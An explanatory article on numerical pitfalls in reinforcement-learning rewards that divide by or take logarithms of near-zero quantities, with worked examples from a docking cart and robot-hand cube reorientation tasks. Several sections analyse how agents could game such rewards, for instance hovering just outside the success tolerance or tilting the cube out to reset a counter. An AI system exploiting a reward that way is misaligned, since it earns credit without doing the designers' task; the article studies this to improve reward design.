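# Reward terms that divide by, or take the logarithm of, a quantity near zero

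## What goes wrong when a reward divides by a number near zero

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each step, the agent picks an action, the state of its surroundings changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A designer usually writes the formula for that number, called the reward function, and often builds it as a sum of parts called reward terms. For example, a robot arm might receive one term for being near its target and another, negative term for the electricity it uses.

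Many reward functions contain a term that divides by a quantity or takes its logarithm, such as one over the distance to a goal, progress over elapsed time, or the log of a probability. These terms behave well for most values of that quantity but badly when it is close to zero.

A cart on a track starts three cells from a charging dock. Every move earns a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the cart arrives. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so driving straight to the dock returns −3 and first going one cell the wrong way returns −5. Many designers also discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor gamma for each step of delay. With gamma at 0.9, the direct trip returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and the detour about −4.10. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy has an expected return (the average over any chance involved) at least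 as high as any other policy's from every state. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this definition in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). The cart's optimal policy is to drive towards the dock.

A reward of −1 per move has no numerical problems, but it doesn't indicate whether the cart is getting closer to its target, so designers use distance instead. Negative distance, −d, rises by 0.1 for every 10 centimetres the cart moves closer. One over distance rises by only 0.11 when the cart moves from 1 metre to 0.9, but by 5 when it moves from 0.2 to 0.1. A steep signal near the target makes sense because the last part of a task is often the hard part. A robot hand turning a cube can likewise be rewarded with one over the remaining angle. The logarithm, −ln d, is milder and rises by 0.69 each time the distance halves.

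Ratios also get rid of units. The speed-up ratio, a baseline program's runtime divided by a new program's, is 2 whether the runtime fell from ten seconds to five or from ten milliseconds to five, so an agent can train on both cases without the slower program dominating the reward. Dividing an error by its usual spread likewise makes errors in dollars and errors in degrees comparable. A logarithm turns the probability of a long text, which is a product of many small probabilities, into a sum. These are decent reasons to keep division and logarithms in reward functions, but a designer who uses them needs to know which of three failures to expect: a reward that is huge even when computed exactly, one that is wrong because of rounding, or one that is undefined.

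### Correct and huge

When the cart is d = 0.001 metres from the dock, the reward 1/d is 1,000. The division is valid, but the result is much larger than the other rewards. A cart parked 10 centimetres from the dock gets 10 per step, so it needs a hundred steps to match one step at a millimetre. If a second term subtracts 0.5 per step for electricity use, it has almost no effect once the cart is close. Rare events also start to matter, since a policy with a one-in-a-hundred chance of spending a single step at one millimetre gets an expected reward of 10 from that chance alone.

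Dividing by a small distance also amplifies measurement noise. If the distance sensor can be off by a millimetre either way, then at a true distance of 2 millimetres it reads anything from 1 to 3, and the reward varies between 1,000 and 333 while the cart stands still. With a reward of −d, the same noise would change the reward by at most 0.002.

A reward of −ln d grows much more slowly than 1/d as the distance d approaches zero. At a thousandth of a metre, −ln d is 6.9, and at a millionth it is 13.8, while 1/d is a million. The logarithmic reward is still unbounded, but d has to be extremely small before the reward becomes too large.

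### Wrong because of rounding

Much machine-learning code uses float32, the common 32-bit number format, which keeps about seven leading decimal digits of each number. The gap between adjacent representable numbers therefore grows with their size. Near 1 the gap is about 0.0000001, and near 10,000 it is about 0.001 (exactly 1/1,024). At 16,777,216 it reaches 2, so adding 1 to that number leaves it unchanged.

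Huge rewards make small ones relatively unimportant, and rounding can also drop the small ones from the total. If a cart has collected 10,000 from a few very close approaches and the next reward is 0.0004, a float32 total stays at 10,000.

The other consequence is catastrophic cancellation, the loss of accuracy when a program subtracts two nearly equal rounded numbers. David Goldberg, in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (1991), works through a case with three decimal digits. The expression is b² − 4ac, from the formula for quadratic equations, with b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28:

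- b² is 11.1556, which rounds to 11.2
- 4ac is 11.1264, which rounds to 11.1
- the exact difference is 0.0292, and the computed difference is 0.1

The answer is more than three times too large. The subtraction was exact, since 11.2 − 11.1 is 0.1, but its inputs had already been rounded. The rounding error was small relative to numbers around 11, but large relative to the difference left after the leading digits cancelled. Goldberg points out that subtraction is benign when both inputs are exact. A reward that divides 1 by this difference would be 10 instead of 34.

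This can happen to the cart because its distance from the dock is the difference between two positions. Suppose a simulator stores positions in float32, in metres from the origin, and the dock is at exactly 10,000. The simulator subtracts the cart's and dock's positions, then divides 1 by the difference.

| True distance | Correct 1/d | Distance from stored positions | Computed 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|
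| 100 mm | 10 | 99.6 mm | 10.04 |
| 1.5 mm | 667 | 1.95 mm | 512 |
| 1.4 mm | 714 | 0.98 mm | 1,024 |
| 0.4 mm | 2,500 | 0 | infinite |

At 10 centimetres the error is 0.4 percent, too small to notice. Between 1.5 and 1.4 millimetres the correct reward rises by 7 percent, while the computed reward doubles. An agent trained on these rewards partly learns where the float32 grid points lie. The error is worse still in the last row, where the two stored positions are identical.

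If the reward were −d, the same simulator would give −0.00098 instead of −0.0014 in the third row, an error of about 0.0004. The same rounding produces an error of 310 when the reward divides by the rounded value.

### Undefined

A singular state is one in which a denominator or the argument of a logarithm is zero. The zero can come from rounding, as in the table, or it can be the true value, as when a cart on a grid is in the same cell as its dock.

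1/0 and log 0 are undefined in ordinary mathematics. But Goldberg explains that computers following IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, return infinity for 1/0 and minus infinity for log 0. They return NaN ("not a number") for 0/0, because the ratio of two quantities that are both shrinking to zero can approach any value. For example, as x goes to zero, (sin x)/x goes to 1, but (1 − cos x)/x goes to 0.

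If reaching the dock gives an infinite reward, policies that can reach it can no longer be ranked by their expected return. A cart that docks in three steps and a cart that docks in three hundred both have an infinite return, so neither is better. Even a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of touching the dock has an infinite expected return, so it ties with both.

In practice, training usually breaks before such subtleties matter. Many learning algorithms subtract a predicted return from an observed one, and infinity minus infinity is NaN. Any arithmetic operation on a NaN gives another NaN, so one bad reward can spread to the agent's estimates, then to its neural network's weights, and then to every action the network outputs. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the documentation of the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, describes models that become completely corrupted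 this way without any crash. Plain Python stops with an error on division by zero, but NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work, prints a warning and continues by default. A programmer can set NumPy to raise an error instead, but adding 1 to an existing NaN still raises no error. Stable-Baselines3 therefore supplies a wrapper that checks every observation, action and reward, and can halt training at the first invalid value.

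Testing the denominator for zero before dividing is not enough to keep a reward finite. Goldberg notes that on hardware that rounds very small results down to zero, a program can check that x and y differ and still divide by zero when it computes 1/(x − y). IEEE 754 prevents this by adding extra numbers close to zero. But a nonzero denominator can still produce infinity. The largest float32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so dividing 1 by 10⁻⁴⁰ overflows.

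### Guards, limits and new formulas

Designers have three kinds of repair. The cheapest is the epsilon guard, a small positive constant ε that the designer adds to the denominator or to the argument of the logarithm, or uses as its lower limit:

1/(d + ε), or 1/max(d, ε), or log(p + ε)

With ε = 0.01, the cart earns 100 at the dock, 91 at a millimetre and 9.1 at 10 centimetres. The singular state is gone, and the reward far away has hardly changed. Setting ε = 0.00000001 also removes the singular state, but the reward at the dock is then 100 million. The guard always prevents an undefined reward, but whether it prevents a huge one depends on ε, which sets the largest reward in the task even though it tends to look like a technicality in the code.

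The size of the guard also matters for rounding error. In the table's rows for 1.5 and 1.4 millimetres, a guard of 0.01 reduces the reward error to about 4 percent, because the denominator no longer depends mainly on the digits affected by rounding. A guard of 10⁻⁸ doesn't reduce the error. The version with max gives the same reward for all distances below ε, so an agent within that distance has no reason to get any closer.

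A saturating transform is a function that limits or compresses large values, and the designer applies it to the reward after computing it:

min(1/d, 5)

With this limit, every distance under 20 centimetres gives a reward of 5. Other ways to shrink large rewards are tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the logarithm of a large ratio, which has no upper limit but reduces 1,000 to 6.9. Clipping rewards to a fixed range is common for agents that play Atari games. A limit caps huge rewards and makes infinite ones finite, but it can't be relied on for 0/0, since tanh of a NaN is still a NaN.

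Reformulation means replacing the formula, either by one that has no singular state or by one that avoids the harmful operation:

−d in place of 1/d

Replacing 1/d with −d, where d is the distance to the dock in metres, gives a reward of 0 at the dock and −0.001 a millimetre away. This changes the reward's value everywhere, so it can change which policy is optimal. The other kind of reformulation changes only the order of the arithmetic, so under exact arithmetic it keeps the same values and the same optimal policy. In Goldberg's example, x² − y² loses accuracy when x and y are close, but the algebraically equal (x − y)(x + y) does not, because it subtracts before any squaring has introduced rounding errors.

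Goldberg warns that the rearranged formula gains much less if x and y are already rounded versions of something else. For the cart, algebra can't recover the fractions of a millimetre that rounding has already removed. The simulator has to store the cart's offset from the dock from the start, so that 0.0014 keeps all seven of its significant digits.

Logarithms need similar care when their argument is close to 1. Goldberg calculates the value of $100 deposited every day for a year at 6 percent interest, compounded daily. The exact total is $37,614.05, but direct calculation in float32, which has 24 binary digits of precision, gives $37,615.45. The error comes from adding 1 to 0.0001643836, which drops the last digits of the small number before the program compounds the result 365 times. A routine that computes ln(1 + x) accurately for small x reduces the error to two cents.

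### Why a repair can change the best behaviour

Adding a guard or a cap, or switching to −d, can change the behavior the agent learns, even though all three repairs seem to respect the designer's intentions. Under each of them, a closer cart never earns less than a more distant one.

An agent ranks policies by summed reward, and an increasing transform of each step's reward can reverse the order of the sums. Suppose path A gives a reward of 10 and then 0, while path B gives 4 and then 4. Path A has the higher total, 10 to 8. If each reward is capped at 5, path A gives 5 and then 0, path B still gives 4 and 4, and path B has the higher total, 8 to 5. Any cap below 8 has this effect. The square root also reverses the order, although it has no flat part where different rewards become equal. Path A then totals 3.16 and path B totals 4.

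The same reversal occurs with actual formulas in the cart example. A dash spends one step 10 centimetres from the dock and the next at 1 metre, while a steady policy spends both steps at 40 centimetres.

| Reward per step | Dash | Steady | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/d | 11.0 | 5.0 | dash |
| 1/(d + 0.01) | 10.1 | 4.9 | dash |
| 1/(d + 1) | 1.41 | 1.43 | steady |
| min(1/d, 3) | 4.0 | 5.0 | steady |
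| −d | −1.1 | −0.8 | steady |

A small guard does not change the choice, but a large one reverses it. Which result is right depends on the task. The guards in the bottom three rows break the reward if the goal is a single close approach, but fix it if the cart is supposed to stay near the dock.

A cap can also change the optimal action in single-step episodes if chance is involved, because an expected return is a kind of sum. Knox and colleagues give an example, though they use it for a different argument. One action safely pays 0, and the other pays either a prize or −10, with equal probability. With a prize of 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is optimal. With a prize of 9, it is worth −0.5, so the safe action is optimal. A cap that lowered the prize from 11 to 9 would therefore change the optimal action, even though winning would still be better than the safe outcome and the safe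 outcome better than losing.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant never affects which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics of the task, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of such a task.) Rescaling only one term can change which policies are optimal. For example, measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies 1/d by 0.01. If the electricity term stays at −0.5 per step, the balance between the two shifts a hundredfold. At 10 centimetres from the dock, the distance term falls from 10 to 0.1, and it is no longer optimal for the cart to keep its motor running.

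Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when all episodes from a given state have the same length, so that every return changes by the same amount. Otherwise, longer episodes receive the constant more times. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 for each step on the way to a goal, much like the first version of the cart. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, every optimal policy avoids the goal, because reaching it ends the rewards. Rewards learned from human preferences have the same problem. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the preference data can leave such a constant undetermined, and its value can determine whether ending the episode is desirable.

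When a reward uses the logarithm of a distance, changing the units adds a constant to the reward at each step. Suppose the cart's reward is −ln d per step, where d is its distance from the dock, and the episode ends once the cart is within a centimetre of the dock. At half a metre, the reward is +0.69 if d is in metres and −3.91 if d is in centimetres, and the difference of 4.61 is the same at every distance. In metres, the reward is positive at every step inside the last metre, so without a discount the cart does best to hover there for as long as it can. In centimetres, the reward is negative at every step before arrival, so the cart should reach the dock quickly.

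A designer can also pick any bounded function Φ of the state and add gamma × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward without changing which policies are optimal. In a discounted task that never ends, the discounted sum of these additions depends only on the starting state, so the returns of all policies shift equally. In episodes that end, the sum also includes a term from Φ at the final state, which must be zero or at least not depend on what the agent did. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the 1999 theorem behind this, which also has a converse. If a change to the reward must preserve the optimal policies without any assumptions about the task, it has to take this form, apart from a positive scale factor and an added constant. Capping a reward, guarding its denominator or replacing 1/d with −d generally doesn't take this form,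 so whether such a change preserves the optimal policy depends on the task and the numbers in it.

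## Turning a cube in a robot hand: one over the remaining angle

In a common robotics test, a robot hand turns a cube on its palm until the cube matches a target orientation. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for NVIDIA's simulator of the same name, which runs thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on one graphics chip. The simulated robot is a Shadow Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. The agent controls 20 of those joints and sends new commands 60 times a second. Once the cube is close enough to the target orientation, the agent earns a bonus and gets a new target.

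Closeness here means the remaining angle, the size of the single rotation that would bring the cube to its target. It runs from 0 to 3.14 radians, which is half a turn, and 0.1 radians is 5.7 degrees. An agent could hardly learn from the bonus alone. A cube in a random orientation has a chance of about 1 in 19,000 of being within 0.1 radians of its target, and about 1 in 300 of being within 0.4. The reward therefore also contains a term that grows as the angle shrinks:

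reward = 1/(|angle| + 0.1) − 10 × distance − 0.0002 × (sum of squared commands) + 250 on reaching the target

The distance is how far the cube has drifted from its reference position in the hand, in metres. The angle term is a level reward, meaning that the agent receives it at every step it spends in a good state.

When the cube is far from its target angle, turning it closer adds little reward. Turning it from 3.14 to 3.05 radians adds 0.009, and a drift of 0.9 millimetres cancels that. Turning it by the same 0.09 radians from 0.2 to 0.11 adds 1.43, which is more than the penalty for a drift of 14 centimetres. The simulator treats the cube as dropped at 24 centimetres. The penalty on commands is small, at most 0.004 per step when all 20 commands are at full strength.

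### Constants in published tasks

The appendix of *Isaac Gym* gives both the formula and the reward code, and the guard and both weights are the same in each. The four-fingered Allegro Hand has the same reward. A third robot, the TriFinger, has to move a cube to a target position as well as turn it, and its angle term has a smaller guard. MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose* documents a later version of the Shadow Hand task, with the original guard and weights but a much smaller bonus.

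| Task | Angle term | Tolerance (radians) | Bonus | Distance weight | Command weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and Allegro Hands, *Isaac Gym* | 1/(angle + 0.1) | 0.4 or 0.1 | 250 | −10 | −0.0002 |
| TriFinger, *Isaac Gym* | 1/(3 × angle + 0.01) | none in the reward | none | separate distance term | fingertip speed instead |
| Shadow Hand, MotrixLab | 1/(angle + 0.1) | 0.1 | 2 | −10 | −0.0002 |

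Researchers were still using this form in 2026. In *PTLD*, Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026) train a hand in simulation and transfer the skill to a real Allegro Hand that relies on touch sensors. Their reward has 17 terms, including 2/(angle + ε) and a bonus of 5 for being within tolerance. The main text gives the tolerance as 0.25 radians, but the appendix gives 20 degrees (0.35 radians) for the simulation and about 30 degrees for the real hand. *Rotation-Aware Point-Cloud Embeddings for Vision-Based In-Hand Reorientation* (2026) uses the standard task from Isaac Lab, Isaac Gym's successor, unchanged. That task's reward also includes a weight divided by (angle + ε) and a success bonus.

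### What the guard controls

The guard ε caps the angle term at 1/ε. It also sets the width of the steep region, because the term falls to half its maximum when the angle equals ε.

| Remaining angle | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 | 0.309 | 0.317 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 9.99 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The three columns barely differ for angles above 1 radian, but at zero they differ by a factor of a thousand. With ε = 0.0001, the reward exceeds 5,000 only within 0.0001 radians (0.006 degrees) of the target. A cube turning at one radian per second moves 0.017 radians between commands, so it would nearly always jump over that region. Faster movements make this worse, and agents do learn them. In *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation*, Chen, Xu and Agrawal (2021) trained a simulated Shadow Hand on more than 2,000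 object shapes with a tolerance of 0.1 radians. Their agent learned to throw an object into the air with a spin and catch it when its orientation matched the target.

A smaller guard ε therefore mostly increases the reward for holding the cube still at exactly the right angle. Suppose the cube turns steadily from half a turn away to the target at one radian per second. With ε = 0.1, the agent collects about 210 on the way, then 600 for every second at rest on the target. With ε = 0.0001, it collects about 620 on the way, averaged over where the steps fall, then 600,000 for every second at rest, so it can gain reward by spending a long time correcting the last hundredth of a degree.

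The Shadow Hand agent never holds the cube at the target orientation for long, because it receives a new target as soon as it reaches the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.1, the angle is larger than 0.1 on every step except the successful one, so on those steps the term stays below 5 with a guard of 0.1 and below 10 with no guard. Without the guard, the term could still be huge on a successful step if the cube landed almost exactly on the target. The TriFinger's reward has no bonus or tolerance, so only the 0.01 in the denominator limits the angle term, and a cube at rest in the right orientation earns 100 per step from that term before weighting.

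### Infinite returns without a guard

Suppose the designer removes the guard and lets the hand hold the cube near one target indefinitely. A policy that halves the remaining angle at every step never reaches zero, so every single reward is finite. The return can still be infinite. After t steps the angle is angle₀/2ᵗ, so the reward is 2ᵗ/angle₀, and with a discount of gamma per step it contributes

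gammaᵗ × 2ᵗ/angle₀ = (2 × gamma)ᵗ/angle₀

to the return. If gamma is exactly 1/2, every step contributes the same amount. If gamma is larger, every step contributes more than the one before. The sum is infinite in both cases. At a typical gamma of 0.99, each contribution is 1.98 times the previous one.

A slower policy that removes 10 percent of the angle per step adds (gamma/0.9)ᵗ/angle₀ to the return at step t, and these terms sum to infinity for gamma of 0.9 or more. At 0.99, even a policy that removes 1 percent per step has an infinite return. All of these policies tie, although the first one is better at the task.

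Adding a guard of 0.1 to the angle before dividing caps the angle term at 10 per step, so with gamma at 0.99 its discounted sum can't exceed 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. From a starting angle of 1 radian, the halving policy gets about 960 and the 10 percent policy about 800.

Noise can make the expected reward infinite even for a single step. Suppose a controller aims at a point on a line and lands anywhere within 10 centimetres of it with equal probability, and the reward is 1/distance in metres. Landings between 1 and 10 centimetres away contribute about 23 to the expected reward. Landings between 1 millimetre and 1 centimetre away are a tenth as likely, but their rewards are ten times as large, so they also contribute about 23. Each successive band, a tenth the width of the one before, adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many bands, so the total is infinite.

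In a plane, close landings are much rarer, because the area of a small disc shrinks with the square of its radius. For a disc of radius 10 centimetres, the bands contribute 18, 1.8, 0.18 and so on, for a total of 20. In three-dimensional space the total is 15. The average in the plane is finite, but the variance is still infinite, so averages over a limited number of trials would remain erratic. (The logarithm of the distance, which some robots that fit parts together train on, has a finite average even on a line.)

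The cube can rotate about three axes, and small rotations behave like small displacements in three-dimensional space. If its orientation errors are spread over all three axes, the expected value of 1/angle is finite. For a knob that turns about only one axis, the expected value is infinite as long as small errors on both sides of zero are possible.

### When it pays to wait outside the tolerance

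A guard keeps the return finite, but rewarding the agent at every step for being close causes another problem. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a guard of 0.1, an agent that holds the cube at 0.11 radians gets 1/0.21 = 4.76 per step. If it turns the cube another hundredth of a radian, it gets the bonus and a new target. A random new target is 2.2 radians away on average, and at that angle the term gives only 0.43 per step.

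Whether waiting is better depends on the bonus B and on the number of steps n needed to reach the next target. Call the waiting reward w per step, and the average reward while turning m per step. Over n steps, waiting earns n × w, while collecting the bonus and turning to the next target earns B + n × m. Collecting is better when

B > n × (w − m)

For a steady turn from 2.2 radians to 0.1, m is 1.16. This leaves out the distance and command penalties, which are probably similar in both cases. With B = 250, collecting is better as long as the next target is at most 69 steps away, or 1.2 seconds at 60 commands per second. In Makoviychuk and colleagues' other version of the task, with 20 commands per second, the limit would be about 3.5 seconds.

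| Guard | Waiting reward per step | Turning reward per step | Most steps worth turning, B = 250 | Most steps worth turning, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 637 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 4.76 | 1.16 | 69 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8.33 | 1.43 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 9.08 | 1.47 | 32 | 0 |

The limit is proportional to the bonus, so doubling B doubles the limit. A smaller guard lowers the limit, but reducing the guard below 0.01 makes little further difference because the tolerance already keeps the waiting reward under 10. A larger tolerance raises the limit. At a tolerance of 0.4 radians, an agent waiting just outside gets 1.96 per step, and with a bonus of 250 it should go for the next target if that takes no more than about 225 steps.

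Discounting also favours the bonus, because the agent gets it immediately and gives up the waiting reward only gradually. With gamma at 0.99, a guard of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit for B = 250 rises from 69 steps to about 105. Waiting forever is worth 4.76/(1 − 0.99) = 476, so a bonus above 476 is worth collecting however long the next turn takes.

If reaching the target ended the episode, a bonus of 250 would be too small, because the agent would give up future rewards worth 476. Its optimal policy would be to hold the cube just short of success. Chen, Xu and Agrawal do end episodes at success when training a policy that works from camera images, but that policy learns by copying another policy, without rewards, so it has no incentive to wait.

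The published results suggest that the Isaac Gym agents weren't waiting. Makoviychuk and colleagues report that the standard version reaches 10 successes in a row at a return of about 3,000. That is about 300 per success, and the bonus accounts for 250 of it.

In MotrixLab's task, the agent gets the bonus of 2 at every step within the tolerance, and the target changes only after 50 successful steps, so the bonus is not as inadequate as it looks in the table. A perfectly aligned cube earns 12 per step, far more than one just outside the tolerance. The agent's incentive to stall comes at the fiftieth step instead. If leaving the tolerance resets the counter to zero, as the documentation's phrase "consecutive success counter" suggests, the agent can hold the cube in place for 49 steps, tilt it out for one step and bring it back. Each tilt reduces its total reward by about 7, so it averages almost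 12 per step until the episode ends at step 1,000. An agent that accepts each new target and spends 60 steps turning the cube to it averages about 6 per step.

In Chen, Mukadam and colleagues' reward, the bonus of 5 is also small compared with the angle term. If their ε were 0.1, holding the object at 0.36 radians, just outside the simulated tolerance, would earn 4.35 per step, so the bonus would be worth little more than one step of holding still. They add a streak reward that grows with the number of targets reached, to encourage the hand to complete one after another. If the agent gets that reward at every step, each further success raises its reward per step for the rest of the episode, which a single bonus doesn't do. Another remedy is to reward reductions in the angle, as *Learning a Shape-Conditioned Agent for Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation of Various Objects* does, so that the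 agent earns nothing from that term while the cube is motionless.

### Computing a small angle accurately

All of these numbers are based on the exact remaining angle. But the program has to compute that angle from two orientations, and the obvious formula is inaccurate near zero, where the reward is steepest.

Simulators usually store an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. To find the rotation between the cube and its target, the program multiplies the cube's quaternion by the conjugate of the target's (the same quaternion with three signs flipped). For a remaining angle θ, one of the four numbers in the result is cos(θ/2), up to a sign. The other three form a vector of length sin(θ/2). So there are two ways to recover the angle:

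θ = 2 × arccos(|cosine part|) or θ = 2 × arcsin(length of the vector part)

The cosine and sine formulas for the angle are equal in exact arithmetic but not in float32. Near zero, cos(θ/2) is about 1 − θ²/8. At 0.001 radians that is 1 − 0.000000125, which is only about two float32 steps below 1, since the spacing there is about 0.00000006. Below about 0.0005 radians, the cosine rounds to exactly 1 and the computed angle is 0. The sine avoids this problem because sin(θ/2) is about θ/2, and float32 can represent small numbers very finely.

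The following table shows the effect of that one rounding on the reward, with a guard of 0.0001.

| True angle | Angle from arccos | Correct reward | Computed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01001 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.00098 | 909 | 929 |
| 0.0004 | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

With the published guard of 0.1, the values in the last row would be 9.96 and 10, a negligible difference. The choice of formula matters only if a designer also shrinks or removes the guard.

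The code in *Isaac Gym* uses arcsin. Rounding in the quaternion product still causes errors of around a ten-millionth of a radian, but that is only about one part in ten thousand of an angle of 0.001 radians. Arcsin loses accuracy close to half a turn, where the sine is near 1, just as arccos does near zero. Errors near half a turn are harmless because the angle term is almost flat there. At 3.14 radians, an angle error of 0.0005 changes the reward by only 0.00005. A program that needs accuracy at both ends can use the two-argument arctangent of the length of the quaternion's vector part and its cosine part.

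The code also limits the vector length to at most 1 before taking the arcsin. Rounding can produce a length of 1.0000001, which has no arcsin, and the result would be NaN. With the arcsin formula, this can happen only near half a turn, but with arccos it can happen when the cube is almost perfectly aligned, so successful agents would trigger it. The printed formula for the Shadow Hand mistakenly takes the larger of 1 and the length, which would give every orientation an angle of half a turn or NaN. The code correctly takes the smaller. MotrixLab also ends the episode if the angle or the distance is NaN.

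### Comparing the designed reward with the task itself

The designer of a hand task wants the cube to reach its targets. The angle term, the distance penalty and their weights serve that goal, but an agent can earn a high reward from these terms without doing the task as well as possible. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) measured how much room for improvement such designed rewards leave.

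They used nine Isaac Gym tasks, including the Shadow and Allegro Hands, and 20 tasks for pairs of robot hands. Each task had two rewards. The heuristic reward was the full designed formula, which for the Allegro Hand includes 1/(angle + ε). The task reward for hand tasks was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and for walking robots it measured progress or how well the robot followed the commanded speed. They trained each method five times per task and judged every policy by the task reward alone, rescaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and a policy trained on the heuristic reward got 1.

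Policies trained only on the task reward generally did worse than policies trained only on the heuristic reward. This is consistent with how unlikely a policy is to hit a target by accident, and it's a good argument for terms like 1/(angle + ε), despite their faults. Policies trained on the sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than those trained on the heuristic reward alone. In separate tests on three tasks, including the Allegro Hand, results with the sum were sensitive to the heuristic reward's weight.

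Lee and colleagues also tried adding gamma × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the task reward, with the heuristic reward as Φ. This addition preserves the optimal policies, but agents trained with it did no better than agents trained on the task reward alone. The experiments measured the policies that agents found, and an unchanged optimal policy is of limited use if the agent can't find it in the available training time.

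The paper's own method, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. The first maximises only the heuristic reward. The second maximises the sum of the heuristic and task rewards, under the constraint that it must do at least as well on the task as the first. The algorithm raises the weight of the task reward when the second policy falls behind and lowers it when that policy is ahead. Each policy collects half of the training data and both learn from all of it, so comparing them doesn't need extra simulation. Averaged over the 29 tasks, HEPO had a 62 percent probability of beating a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone, and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 50 percent.

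The gap was much larger for rewards that the designers had less time to tune. Lee and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Half tested their drafts with HEPO and half with PPO, the standard training algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained policies with both methods on all 12 rewards. On a scale where PPO with the benchmark's original reward scores 1, PPO averaged 0.44 with the students' rewards and HEPO averaged 0.94, leaving out the best and worst quarter of runs. HEPO was clearly better on 9 of the 12. Some rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights, such as a weight of 1 on the penalty for commands where the original had 7.5. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned more by moving away from the cabinet.

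This is decent evidence that carefully tuned rewards still leave some room for better task performance, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the angle term. The 62 percent is an average over many tasks, most with quite different formulas. Lee and colleagues also didn't vary ε or the bonus, so their results don't show whether any of the hands had learned to wait. A direct test would be to train the same hand with bonuses of 2 and 250, replace the target at every success, and count how many steps the cube spends just outside the tolerance.

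## Paying for getting closer instead of being close

A group at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) switched from a level reward to a change reward partway through training a robot hand. A change reward rewards only the improvement since the previous step. This removes the hand's incentive to wait near its target and requires no division.

The DLR hand has four fingers and points downwards, so it drops the cube if it loosens its grip. It has no cameras and relies on sensors in its joints. Pitz, Röstel and colleagues (2023), in *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, began training in simulation with a formula from Chen, Xu and Agrawal:

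reward = a/(angle + ε) − min(b × distance⁴, limit) + a bonus for success or a penalty for a drop

They then replaced it with this one:

reward = min(c × (previous angle − angle), limit) − e × (distance − previous distance)

The letters a, b, c and e are weights, and the distance is how far the cube has drifted from its reference position. The new formula has no success bonus or drop penalty, because turning the cube towards the target already increases the reward and dropping it reduces the reward through the distance term. Pitz and colleagues made the switch because they find an episode's total reward easier to interpret when angles and distances enter it linearly. They also say that limiting each step's gain discourages the policy from specialising in the simulated conditions that give the most reward, since training varies the friction and the cube's size and mass.

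Success on Pitz and colleagues' benchmark rose from 0.68 to 0.99. Each figure should come from 576 simulated trials (24 target orientations, three friction settings and eight repeats), so luck in the trials can't explain the gap. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because when they switched rewards they also changed a filter setting to slow the hand's movements. They also continued from the first policy's weights, so the second policy had more training, and part of the first stage used weaker gravity. A fair test would continue training from the same weights with the new filter setting and the old reward.

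The old reward may well have encouraged waiting. The learning algorithm treated success, but not running out of time, as the end of an episode, which makes hovering just outside the tolerance more attractive. Pitz and colleagues don't report how the other 32 percent of trials failed, so this is only one possible explanation.

Rewards for change in distance were in use before 2023. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) rewarded the reduction in distance to the goal state, added 5 for each goal reached, and subtracted 20 for a drop.

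### Why waiting earns nothing

Without a limit or a discount, the angle rewards in an episode add up to

(θ₀ − θ₁) + (θ₁ − θ₂) + … + (θ_last₋₁ − θ_last) = θ₀ − θ_last

where θ₀ is the starting angle and θ_last the final one. Every angle in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. A hand that turns the cube from 2.2 radians to 0.1 earns 2.1, whether it goes directly, makes a detour or pauses for a minute. Holding the cube still at 0.11 radians earns 0 per step, compared with 4.76 under the inverse-angle reward with a guard of 0.1.

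The program has to measure both angles in each difference against the same target. Otherwise, when the hand reaches one target and is given the next, the angle could jump from 0.1 to 2.2, and the program would penalize the hand by 2.1 for succeeding.

A discount makes speed matter. The discounted sum of the changes, over an episode without end, is

θ₀ − (1 − gamma) × (θ₁ + gamma × θ₂ + gamma² × θ₃ + …)

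so with gamma at 0.99, the change reward ranks policies exactly as a level reward of −0.01 × angle would. The best policy reduces the angle quickly and keeps it small. Covering 2.1 radians in 21 equal steps earns 1.90, and taking 42 steps earns 1.72.

### Limiting gains and limiting losses

The DLR formula limits how much the hand can gain in a step, but not how much it can lose. Each row of the table shows the effect when the hand turns the cube 0.3 radians away from the target and back, with gains limited to 0.1 radians per step.

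| Movement | No limit | Gains limited | Losses limited | Both limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away in 1 step, back in 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
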